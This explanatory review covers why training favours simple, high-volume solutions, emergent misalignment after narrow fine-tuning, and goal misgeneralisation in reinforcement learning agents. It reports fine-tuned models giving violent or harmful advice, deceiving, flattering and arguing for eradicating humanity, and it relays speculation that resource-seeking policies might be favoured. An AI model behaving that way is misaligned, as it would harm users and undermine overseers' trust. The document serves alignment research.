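When two policies earn the same reward, a search with some randomness is more likely to find the one that far more weight settings implement. The amount of weight space a solution occupies is its volume. Volume matters when solutions earn equal training reward because it can differ between them by enormous factors, and because solutions that use less of the network tend to have larger volumes.

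### Why simpler solutions occupy more volume

Suppose a hidden unit has 100 incoming weights and one outgoing weight, and any weight that affects the output must lie within a window covering 1% of its range for the network to fit the data. If a solution uses the unit, all 101 weights must lie within their windows, which happens in a random draw with probability 10⁻²⁰². If a solution doesn't need the unit, only the outgoing weight has to be close to zero and the other 100 can take any value, so the probability is 10⁻². Solutions that leave this one unit unused therefore occupy 10²⁰⁰ times as much volume in weight space as solutions that use it.

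Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove a result of this kind. Suppose a network of width W and depth D is drawn uniformly at random from all the weight settings that fit n training examples. If a smaller network of width w and depth d can explain the data, the random network's error rate on new inputs is at most about wdWD/n, ignoring constants and logarithms. The number of examples needed therefore grows with wdWD rather than with the large network's number of weights, which is roughly W²D. With w = 10, d = 3 and W = 1,000, that is 30WD instead of 1,000WD. The bound holds because so many of the large network's weight settings behave almost like the small network that they far outnumber those that fit the data but generalise badly.

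A second argument reaches the same conclusion by counting random draws. Suppose a procedure draws random weights until one draw fits all the training data, and a single draw implements the target function with probability p. On average it stops within 1/p draws. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) explain in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* that the procedure has in effect chosen among about 1/p functions, however many the network could express. If the target is simple, p is relatively large, so the procedure chooses among relatively few functions.

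### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, makes volume precise. A model is singular, roughly, if some changes to its weights leave its outputs the same, as happens in almost every neural network. Let w* be a weight setting that is at least as good as its neighbours, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss or regret exceeds that of w* by at most ε. (Regret is the gap between a policy's expected return and the best achievable.) For small ε,

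V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ,

sometimes with an extra logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. A small λ means that the volume shrinks slowly as the tolerance tightens. With two weights x and y, each confined to a fixed range, the possibilities include these.

| Regret near the optimum | Near-optimal region | λ | Shrinkage when ε falls 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | a disc | 1 | 10,000-fold |
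| x² | a strip, with y free | 1/2 | 100-fold |
| x⁴ | a wider strip, with y free | 1/4 | 10-fold |

In a model with d weights where every direction matters, as in the first row, λ is d/2. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) notes that singular models have a lower λ, so they can be much more compressible than their number of weights suggests.

λ is not the same thing as flatness. In the earlier example of a network that multiplies its input by a and then by b, evolution strategies preferred a = b = 1 to a = 2, b = 0.5 because the reward curves less sharply there. Both settings lie on the same smooth curve of perfect solutions, and both have λ = 1/2. Curvature changes the constant c but not the exponent.

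### Free energy

Bayesian learning starts from a prior, a probability distribution over weights, and reweights it by how well each setting fits the data. The result is the posterior. If the fit contributes a factor exp(−nG(w)), where n is the number of samples and G(w) the regret, the posterior weight of a region around w* is proportional to the average of that factor over the region. Settings whose regret exceeds G(w*) by much more than 1/n contribute almost nothing. What remains is a volume of about V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ), multiplied by exp(−nG(w*)). Taking the negative logarithm gives the free energy,

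F ≈ nG(w*) + λ ln n,

and the region with the lowest free energy has the most posterior weight. The first term charges for regret and the second for complexity.

When two policies have equal regret, the first term cancels. If one has λ = 10 and the other λ = 12, then at n = 1,000 the simpler policy has 1,000² = 1,000,000 times the posterior weight, up to constants that depend on the prior and on c. This factor keeps growing with more data, and at n = 10,000 it is 100 million. *Patterning* (2026) states more generally that λ determines which algorithm gets the most posterior weight among alternatives with equal loss.

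When the simpler policy is slightly worse, the outcome depends on n. Suppose its regret is 0.01 higher and its λ is again 2 lower.

| n | Cost of higher regret | Saving from lower λ | Posterior favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 9.2 | the simpler policy, about 3,700 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 13.8 | the simpler policy, about 45 to 1 |
| 3,000 | 30 | 16.0 | the better policy, about 1.2 million to 1 |

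The posterior switches from one policy to the other at n ≈ 1,460, where n/ln n equals the difference in λ divided by the difference in regret. The odds change fast on either side of that point, so the switch appears sudden.

### The extension to reinforcement learning

Watanabe's theory covers models that predict data. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends it to policies trained on reward by treating exp(−regret) as if it were a probability. Each sample is a whole episode. If a different policy generated the episode, it is weighted by the ratio of its probability under the policy being evaluated to its probability under the policy that generated it. The environment's unknown dynamics cancel out of this ratio. The paper then proves that the free-energy formula holds for the resulting generalised posterior.

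The theorem applies only if no possible episode earns more than the best expected return from its starting state. A deterministic environment satisfies this condition if the network can represent an optimal policy. A slot machine violates it because a lucky pull pays more than the average. For policies that are only locally optimal, the proof also needs a condition on the variance of the regret estimates, which must be checked case by case. This second condition applies to the claim that the posterior can assign more probability to a simpler policy with higher regret, because such a policy is at best locally optimal. The formula is also an approximation for large n, but the simpler policy is more probable only while n is below the critical value.

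The number of episodes at which the posterior switches also depends on the units of reward. Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies the regret gap by ten but leaves λ unchanged, so in the example above the posterior would switch at about n = 90. The choice of units doesn't affect exact ties, because their regret gap is zero in any units.

Elliott and colleagues tested the theory's qualitative predictions on a mouse that has to reach cheese in an 11-by-11 grid. With probability 1 − α the cheese is in the top-left corner, and otherwise it can be anywhere. They trained the policy, a network with 15 convolutional layers, using REINFORCE. For intermediate values of α, training usually stayed on one plateau for a long time and then moved quickly to the next. They estimated λ in 25 models with α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98.

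| Phase | Behaviour | Mean λ | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28 | 6 |
| 2 | Towards the top-left corner, through the cheese if it lies on the way | 126 | 47 |
| 3 | Straight to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

Each sharp fall in regret came with a sharp rise in λ, as predicted. As expected, the models also took longer to leave phase 1 when the discount factor γ was closer to 1, because a slow route then reduces the return less, so there is less to gain by leaving. At γ = 0.99, with α at 0.6 or 0.7, they skipped phase 2. The delay is weak evidence for the Bayesian account in particular, though, because a smaller gain also means a smaller gradient, which would by itself slow ordinary gradient ascent. The formula also compares true local optima, whereas a plateau may just be a place where the slope is very small.

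The experiment is less informative about equally rewarded policies. Phase 3 contains many of them, since most starting squares have several shortest routes to the cheese, but the estimates group them together. The estimates are also too coarse to rank tied policies. Each unit of λ changes posterior weight by a factor of n, so even a small estimation error would change the predicted odds a thousandfold or more.

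### Gradient training is not Bayesian sampling

All of this describes a posterior, but nobody trains a large network by sampling from one. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) calls Bayesian learning the best understood learning method for singular models, and treats stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which follows gradients computed on small random batches, as a different method. The junction example shows how the results of Bayesian learning and gradient training can differ. If the prior treats both turns alike, the posterior gives left and right the same weight, but exact policy gradient always ends up turning left because it started out leaning that way.

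Under special conditions, SGD samples from the Bayesian posterior. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) observes that SGD would behave like a standard posterior sampler if its gradient noise were equally strong in every direction and at every point, but in real networks the noise varies with both. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows that SGD with a suitably tuned constant step size moves around an optimum with roughly the same distribution as the posterior there. This result covers the neighbourhood of one optimum, so it doesn't establish which optimum the run reaches. *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) comes closer to the geometry that λ describes. It models late-stage SGD as diffusion through a porous material and concludes that SGD settles into a modified posterior that accounts for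 which weights it can reach locally.

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) says it is probably false that training in practice samples weights from the posterior. Even a method that would do so in principle needs unrealistically long runs. In the paper's weaker version of the claim, the optimiser only has to choose reasonably fairly among low-loss weights, and the architecture makes simple functions abundant. Whether SGD is fair enough for this is an empirical question.

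### Does the optimiser or the landscape do the selecting?

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared the functions found by training with those found by random sampling. They counted two networks as the same function if they gave the same labels on a test set. For each combination of architecture and two-class dataset, they trained between 10,000 and a million networks from random starts, stopped each one when it fitted the training data, and counted how often each function appeared. They then estimated each function's posterior probability, which is how often it would appear if one drew weights at random and kept only the draws that fitted the training data. The two probabilities correlated closely across fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks and several variants of SGD. The posterior probabilities ranged over hundreds of orders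 of magnitude, and training found the few most probable functions. The choice of optimiser and batch size had smaller but measurable effects.

Nobody can draw enough random networks to measure such probabilities directly, so Mingard and colleagues used an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, avoided the approximation by using tiny training sets. Their guess-and-check procedure draws random weights until the network classifies every training example correctly. The resulting networks generalised about as well as those trained with SGD, and they concluded that networks can generalise without special help from the optimiser.

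*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) traced that agreement to a poor choice of starting weights. Peleg and Hein used each method to train 2,000 small image classifiers to tell 0 from 7, using 16 examples. With Chiang and colleagues' starting weights, SGD averaged 83.6% on new images and guess-and-check 82.8%. Those weights are so large that the loss becomes tiny as soon as the network gets every training example right, so the gradients vanish and SGD nearly stops. With a standard, smaller initialisation, SGD reached 96.3%, but guess-and-check did not improve, because rescaling a layer of these networks doesn't change which class they choose. Widening the networks improved SGD's results but not guess-and-check's, so Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to the optimiser. Extra depth hurt both methods.

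Theory supports part of this. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studies matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a network, and proves that guess-and-check gets worse with width and becomes inferior to gradient descent. Guess-and-check gets better with depth, which is the opposite of what Peleg and Hein saw in image classifiers.

*High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (2026), a later study with more data, suggested the opposite. It estimated the volume of each combination of training loss and test performance. Networks from the combinations with the largest volume generally did better than networks trained by SGD, especially when the networks were narrow.

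Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the conflict. They used networks in which each weight is +1 or −1, and a sampling method from physics that can estimate very small volumes. The table gives their base model's test accuracy in per cent on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). "Random" is the accuracy at which the volume of networks that fit the training data perfectly is largest.

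| Training examples | MNIST, random | MNIST, gradient descent | Fashion, random | Fashion, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 31.7 | 58.8 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 62.1 | 76.5 |
| 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 67.3 | 76.4 |

In most of their comparisons, the gap in percentage points narrowed with more data, which they think reconciles the earlier results. But that gap can shrink as both methods approach 100% accuracy, even if the ratio of their errors doesn't. On MNIST, the typical random solution made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 examples and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. So more data may bring the two methods closer together, but this evidence suggests it doesn't always, and 600 examples is very few.

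The volume of solutions therefore explains a good deal about which functions training finds, but the optimiser can also have a large effect, particularly in wide networks with little data. These experiments all concern supervised learning. In reinforcement learning, the policy also determines which data is collected, so the optimiser can influence the result through the data as well.

### Equal accuracy at different volumes

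Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *The Grokked Illusion*, studied a property that test accuracy misses: how well a network retains what it has learned when it must also memorise new examples. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 67 with AdamW, a widely used variant of SGD, and obtained a second network by sampling from the largest-volume region at a given training loss. Both scored 100% on held-out sums. The researchers then made each network memorise 500 random examples while continuing to train it on the original ones. Accuracy on the held-out sums fell to about 75% in the AdamW network and about 95% in the sampled one. When the new examples followed a rule similar to the original, the gap shrank to about three percentage points.

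The sampled network's weights changed direction more in most layers, yet it lost less. That fits the idea that it sits in a larger region of solutions, but there was only one starting network of each kind, and the AdamW network had been trained to a lower loss. The sampling also took 120 million steps, a million times as many as AdamW, so the comparison shows that a sturdier solution existed, not that ordinary training would find it. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* suggests that training may miss such solutions because, on tasks of this kind, gradient-based optimisers act like rapid cooling and trap the network before it reaches the larger region.

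### Three meanings of simplicity

"Simple" has meant two different things so far, and arguments about what training favours often bring in a third.

λ describes a particular setting of the weights. Two settings can implement the same policy and have different values of λ. Late in phase 3 of the cheese experiment, λ gradually fell while the policy hardly changed. Nor does a low λ or a large volume mean that the weights look tidy. Zhang and colleagues measured effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions that a weight matrix uses. In the matrix that forms the attention queries it was 97 for the large-volume network and 2 for the AdamW one. Weights that can vary freely without affecting the output will usually look disordered.

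A function's simplicity depends on its outputs, not on how the network computes them. One measure is the length of the shortest program that produces those outputs. Mingard and colleagues found that functions with low complexity in roughly this sense have far higher posterior probability. A function's posterior probability is the total over all the weight settings that implement it, so one setting with a high λ doesn't make the function improbable if others have a low λ. Pakman and colleagues regard the function's simplicity as the more basic explanation, and large volume as a consequence of it.

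The third meaning is the length of a description in ordinary language, and it can be a poor guide to the other two. "Go to the cheese" is shorter than "go up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is", but the first policy had more than eleven times the λ of the second. To go to the cheese, the network has to find the cheese and the mouse in an image and compare their positions, steps that the description leaves out.

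Elliott and colleagues make this leap themselves when discussing their theory's implications. They suggest that a policy of acquiring resources in every environment may be simpler to represent than many policies tailored to particular tasks, and that the posterior might therefore give it more weight even if its regret is higher. That could be true, but they did not estimate λ for either kind of policy. Arguments that training favours certain motives because they are simple are missing the same evidence.

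## Why training on narrow data can change behaviour broadly

Fine-tuning a language model on one narrow kind of bad answer can make it behave badly on unrelated questions. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. They trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws that it did not mention to the user. The model then answered questions unrelated to programming by telling people to electrocute themselves, suggesting violence as a way to make quick money and arguing for eradicating humanity (Domingues, Akhtar et al., 2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*). *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo et al.) reports that experts surveyed before publication had not expected such a result.

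The flawed code does not explain the change by itself. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes two controls from the original experiment, one with secure code and one with insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. Neither produced the effect. The teaching control used almost the same code as the main experiment, as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out, and only the apparent intention behind it differed.

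### A narrow and a general solution

Suppose every training question is about medicine and every training answer is harmful. A model can fit these examples with a narrow solution, giving harmful answers only to medical questions, or with a general solution, giving harmful answers to every question. The training loss does not depend on how the model answers non-medical questions, just as the return on the three-by-three grid did not depend on the corner the agent never entered.

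*Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, by Edward Turner, Anna Soligo, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, investigates why training produces the general solution. The researchers fine-tuned a 48-layer chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, and it became generally misaligned. They then tried to train the model to give bad medical advice without becoming generally misaligned.

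Adding good advice on other subjects to the training data did not confine the misalignment to medicine. The model still became generally misaligned when only a sixth of the examples were bad. With twelve times as much good advice as bad, the general misalignment disappeared, but the model also mostly stopped giving bad medical advice.

A KL penalty did work. GPT-4o rewrote the medical examples as questions and answers on other subjects, such as finance, keeping a closely matching structure. During training on the bad medical advice, the penalty discouraged the model from answering these questions differently from the original chat model.

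| Training data | Bad advice on medical questions | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice only | about 60% | about 40% |
| Bad medical advice diluted 1:12 with good advice | under 5% | 0% |
| Bad medical advice with a KL penalty | up to 65% | 0% |

The penalty had to be strong. With a weaker one, some models gave no misaligned answers to the general questions at first, but started to when the researchers scaled up the weight changes from fine-tuning. Those models had learned the general solution, but too weakly to affect their answers before scaling. Models trained with the strong penalty gave no misaligned answers to these questions even after scaling.

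Training repeatedly on very few examples could also produce a narrow solution. For the smallest adapter (a set of weights added to the model for fine-tuning), this worked with up to about four examples, but with five the model sometimes became generally misaligned. Models trained this way also gave bad medical advice much less often, and in some cases all their misaligned answers were in Mandarin.

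### Efficiency and stability

The researchers compared narrow and general solutions in three set-ups, all at layer 24. The simplest was a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the model's internal activations. The other two were adapters of rank 1 and rank 32, and a higher rank allows more complicated changes.

A solution is efficient, in their sense, if it reaches a low loss with a small weight norm, which is the overall size of the change fine-tuning makes to the weights. They scaled each finished solution by a range of factors and recorded the training loss at each resulting norm. The narrow solutions usually needed a larger norm than the general ones to reach their lowest loss, and that loss was still higher. Fine-tuning starts from no change, so a direction that lowers the loss a lot for a small change in the weights has an early advantage.

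To test stability, they replaced the trained weights x with

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + εy,

where y is random noise perpendicular to x. At ε = 0.1, the new weights keep 99.5% of x and add a tenth of y. As ε grew, the training loss rose faster for the narrow solution in all three set-ups.

They also took models that had learned the narrow solution, removed the KL penalty and continued training on the same bad medical advice. Both the steering vectors and the adapters reverted to the general solution. This is the most informative of the three tests because it shows what the optimiser does when it starts from the narrow solution. Training with the penalty could also turn a general solution into a narrow one, so training can leave either solution, but without the penalty it moved only towards the general one.

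These results support the claim that optimisers tend to reach the general solution, but they also show that this solution has a lower training loss than the narrow one. That difference is enough to explain why an optimiser moves towards it, without any implicit bias. Efficiency and stability could still affect how quickly training gets there. The narrow solutions also had to satisfy a penalty that the general ones did not, which may account for some of their higher loss, although the reversion suggests that there was no better narrow solution close by.

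The general solution requires a smaller change in weights, measured by norm, than the narrow solution, but it changes the outputs more, with about twice the KL divergence from the original chat model even on medical questions. *RL's Razor* argues that on-policy reinforcement learning tends towards solutions with a small KL divergence. If so, it might favour the narrow solution more than supervised fine-tuning does. Domingues and colleagues cite several reports of emergent misalignment after reinforcement learning, so any such tendency is not strong enough to rule it out.

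### Why the general solution fits better

Surprisingly, a model that misbehaves everywhere is better at predicting bad medical advice than one that misbehaves only on medical questions. In the discussion below the post, one of the researchers suggests that the narrow solution depends on an imperfect filter, which has to detect a medical question before the model gives bad advice. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the training answer, so even a rare miss raises the loss sharply.

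Suppose the general solution always gives the harmful answer a probability of 0.6. Its loss is −ln 0.6, or 0.51. The narrow solution gives the harmful answer a probability of 0.7 when the filter works and 0.001 when it fails. If the filter fails on 5% of medical questions, the narrow solution gives the harmful answer a higher average probability, 0.665, but also has a higher average loss, 0.68. Its loss would be lower than the general solution's only if the filter failed on fewer than about 2.4% of medical questions.

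A commenter objects that language models are very good at recognising medical questions. Even a filter that treated every doubtful case as medical would not lead the model to praise Hitler. This is a good objection, and the researcher presents the filter only as a possibility that needs testing. Another commenter proposes an explanation that doesn't require the filter to fail. A general change of character applies to every question, whereas a model learning a conditional policy has to learn how the answer depends on the question, which usually takes more data and training.

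Both explanations assume that the model already has a compact way to represent bad behaviour in general. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard* leaves open why pretraining creates one. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* provides evidence that this representation exists before fine-tuning. It identifies a small set of directions in the original model's activations that four unrelated training domains share. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing them from the gradient instead left it at 26.6%. Adding them to a model that had never been fine-tuned produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. If fine-tuning can reuse a representation the model already has, it is less surprising that the general solution needs only a small change to the weights.

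### Changing the learning schedule

If a good narrow solution existed near the usual training path, a different path might find it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for one by varying the learning schedule, which sets how the step size changes during training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice, using schedules that lowered the step size smoothly, restarted it, or raised and lowered it in cycles.

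They searched for pairs of runs in which one run had both lower training loss and better alignment on unrelated questions, and recorded the largest gap in alignment. The largest gap was 16 to 17 points out of 100 on 24 questions, but between 1.5 and 4.1 points on their largest sets, of 200 and 320 questions. The largest of many noisy differences tends to be large by chance, so a gap that shrinks with more questions is probably mostly noise. Across runs, lower training loss went with worse alignment, with a correlation of 0.84 between loss and alignment score on the 320 questions.

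This fits the comparison of narrow and general solutions, where the narrow solution had a higher loss. A solution like it would not have counted as a success in this search. But the search covered only one model and one dataset, and schedules with the same peak step size often produced nearly identical loss curves. Zhang and colleagues say the runs may have reached the same minimum or several minima that all lead to misalignment. The result makes it less likely that a well-aligned solution with equally low loss is easy to reach, but changing the schedule does not steer the optimiser towards one.

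### Misalignment late in training

Training does not always reach the general solution first. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, with two random seeds each. They counted a model as emergently misaligned if it scored significantly worse on 240 prompts than the same model trained on secure code. Only Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1, both among the largest models, met this criterion with both seeds. Three others met it with one seed. The original finding with GPT-4o did replicate.

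In the seven runs that became misaligned, the models had on average learned 93% of the insecure-code task by the last saved checkpoint before misalignment became detectable. With one seed, DeepSeek-V3.1 reached 93.3% by step 8 of 40, and its alignment declined sharply only after that. So a model can nearly master the narrow task before its behaviour changes more broadly. Similarly, in the junction example, the agent's success rate levelled off long before its choice between left and right settled.

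This limits the claim that optimisers prefer the general solution, because whether the preference shows depends on how long training lasts. The early models had not necessarily learned a stable narrow solution. They may have been moving towards the general one but not yet far enough for the tests to detect it, like the models with a weak KL penalty whose misalignment appeared after scaling. In Schreiber and Goldstein's tests with adversarial prompts, results differed between the two largest models. The early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 did about as well as its secure-code control, while the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved like the fully trained, misaligned version.

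### Which questions change

The general solution affects some questions more than others, and the starting model partly determines which. Zhang and colleagues recorded the model's activations on each test question before the narrow fine-tuning. A linear model given only these activations could predict 20% to 50% of the variation in alignment scores after fine-tuning. The rest must depend on other things, including the training data, because models fine-tuned from the same start on different data score poorly on different questions.

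Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found a simpler predictor of how malicious a model's answer to a question will be after fine-tuning. It is the distance between that question and the average training question in the original model's activations. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, answers tended to be less malicious the greater this distance was, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. They chose the best layer for each model and plotted averages over groups of up to 20 questions, so this correlation probably overstates how well distance predicts the answer to any one question.

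The bad behaviour a model learns from narrow training is strongest on inputs that resemble the training examples and weakens as inputs become less similar, so calling it "general" is misleading. It still extends much further than a person would expect from the topic of the training data.

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on bad answers from each combination of three topics (medicine, finance and sport) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). They found that misalignment spread more readily to the same task on another topic than to another task on the same topic.

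The researchers also tested whether learning a task better changes how far misalignment spreads. They trained a small model from scratch on artificial sequences, with six tasks and five domains. Each task had two valid kinds of answer, which they called aligned and misaligned, although neither was harmful. They trained the model to give aligned answers in every domain, then trained it to give misaligned answers in one domain and counted how often it switched in the other four.

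Transfer was greater on tasks where the model had been more accurate, partly because the model also switched more readily in the training domain on those tasks. When Askin and colleagues measured transfer relative to that switch, the link between accuracy and transfer weakened but did not disappear. They suggest that a model uses the same internal computation across domains for a task it has learned well, so changing the computation in one domain changes it in all of them. For a poorly learned task, it may have a separate method for each domain.

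The experiment used only six tasks and did not isolate this mechanism. If the suggestion is right, the optimiser's tendency towards the general solution depends on what the model has already learned. Where pretraining has produced one shared computation, the model has to learn an exception to it to reach the narrow solution. The experiment also shows that broad transfer does not require a concept of evil, since the two kinds of answer differed only in which parts of a sequence they repeated.

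### One general solution or several

If fine-tuning always reached the same general solution, models trained on different data should show similar internal changes. The evidence is mixed. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between words, by their link to misaligned answers. Three of the five highest-ranked positions were the same in every fine-tuned model.

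Li and colleagues compared the direction in activation space that separates misaligned from aligned answers in each model. A cosine similarity of 1 means two directions are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. For an OLMo model, the directions produced by training on bad medical advice and on risky financial advice had an average similarity of 0.77, but the average was −0.04 between bad medical advice and insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned. Format accounted for much of the difference. When the researchers rewrote the same content from advice into code, or from code into advice, misalignment was on average 52.5% lower in the code version.

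These findings may be compatible, because a shared set of directions can include several that point different ways. But they make it unsafe to assume that training on insecure code produces the same general solution as training on medical advice.

Fine-tuned models also vary in how they misbehave. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets each and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. The average change, as a share of the largest possible increase, ranged from 0.565 in Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 in Qwen3.8-27B, perhaps because the adapters could modify less of Qwen's architecture. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on Betley and colleagues' eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of misbehaviour, though models with very high scores were more alike. So the optimiser may tend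 to settle on broad changes, but not on one particular character.

### Judges, thresholds and response length

Most studies use a language model as a judge to score each answer for alignment and coherence from 0 to 100, and count an answer as misaligned if it is coherent and scores below 30 for alignment. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored identical answers to test how much this procedure affects the result. For a model trained on bad legal advice, the misalignment rate was 26.9% if a score of exactly 30 did not count as misaligned and 42.0% if it did. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, produced a rate of 32.7% either way. For a model trained to express unpopular tastes in art and music, the rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9% depending on the judge and threshold.

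The taste data contained nothing harmful, yet 5.9% of the model's coherent answers counted as misaligned under the averaged scores. Training on harmless answers about manure and similar subjects produced a rate of 4.5%. A low rate after training on bad data may therefore reflect a general weakening of earlier safety training, a different broad change from learning to be malicious. Domingues and colleagues found almost no effect when they trained on the same questions with good answers, which rules out the questions as the cause but leaves the strangeness of the answers as a possible one.

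Disputes about judges weaken claims about how common emergent misalignment is more than they weaken the evidence for why training favours it, because comparisons within one study are safer than absolute rates. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) studied a related effect, in which harmful examples in the prompt make a model misbehave without any training. Three judges agreed closely on a sample of 154 answers, and the order of the main conditions stayed the same at four thresholds. The drop from about 40% misaligned answers to none under a strong KL penalty is much larger than the shifts Gupta and colleagues found. The comparisons of efficiency and stability use the training loss, which doesn't depend on a judge.

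Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad financial advice, then on good advice, then on bad advice again. The good answers were much longer than the bad ones. The model seemed to recover after only 40 good examples, and the second round of bad advice had little effect. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared, and bad advice could misalign the model again.

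Rao and colleagues did reproduce emergent misalignment, so their result is not evidence against a preference for the general solution, but it removes one reason to think that the general solution is shallow and easily undone. Length is also unlikely to explain the difference between the narrow and general solutions for medical advice, because both came from training on the same bad answers.

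## Which goal is learned when several fit the reward

A policy can learn to pursue the wrong goal even when training rewards only behaviour the developer wants. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this failure. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a policy keeps its skills under a distribution shift but earns little reward because it acts as if it had a different goal. For example, a robot that walks steadily to the wrong place has misgeneralised its goal, whereas one that falls over on unfamiliar ground has lost a skill. The skill that a misgeneralising policy keeps can make its mistake worse.

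The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes this from goal misspecification, where the goal people give the system is already an imperfect proxy for what they want, as with the charging point on the three-by-three grid.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues used CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. They trained the agent with PPO on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. Going to the coin and going right therefore earned the same reward throughout training.

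When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. They also worked out how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it. The trained agent missed it less often, so the coin still had some influence on its behaviour.

The behaviour was consistent across random seeds. A policy that went to the coin would have scored just as well in training, so this consistency must come from a strong training bias towards "go right".

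Placing the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and higher shares reduced it further. Varying the goal's position helped less in a maze experiment, where a mouse that had always found cheese in the top-right corner went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then trained other agents with the cheese anywhere in a region around the corner, using a larger region for each new agent. Until the region was quite large, the agents kept using location as a guide, even when a policy that looked for the cheese would have earned more. A proxy goal can therefore survive training even when the intended goal would earn more reward.

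In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Whether this is a failure depends on what the designer intended, since nothing in training indicated whether colour or shape mattered.

The last game rewarded the agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent could use only half of the keys, but it still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chests.

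### What makes a proxy easier to learn

According to Langosco and colleagues, goal misgeneralisation requires two conditions. Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that transfer, and some proxy must correlate with the intended goal in training but not afterwards. Most realistic tasks meet both conditions, so the outcome depends mainly on the biases of the network and the training method. Langosco and colleagues expect a proxy to win when it uses simpler features or gives more frequent feedback than the intended goal.

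The cheese experiment by Elliott and colleagues supports the first explanation, because networks that headed for the corner had a much lower λ than networks that went straight to the cheese.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, varied how prominent a proxy was without changing the reward. Their mouse searches a maze for cheese that nearly always sits on a dish, which is the proxy. The network receives the maze as a stack of grids of zeros and ones, and one grid marks the cheese. When only one other grid marked the dish, ordinary training was fairly good at producing mice that went to the cheese after the researchers separated the two. When more grids repeated the dish's position, ordinary training became much more likely to produce mice that went to the dish. The extra grids added no information, so the way the input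 presents a feature can by itself determine which goal the policy learns.

The parts of one agent can also learn different proxies, even when they share most of their network, as the actor and critic do in CoinRun. The critic gave much higher values to images from the end of a level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor went through it and kept moving right all 114 times it got there. So the critic had learned to value reaching the wall, while the actor had learned to move right. An actor might therefore not pursue the intended goal even if its critic had learned it.

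### When the two goals rarely conflict

Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true one. In a distinguishing level, some policy that is optimal for the proxy does badly on the true goal. The share of distinguishing levels in training is α.

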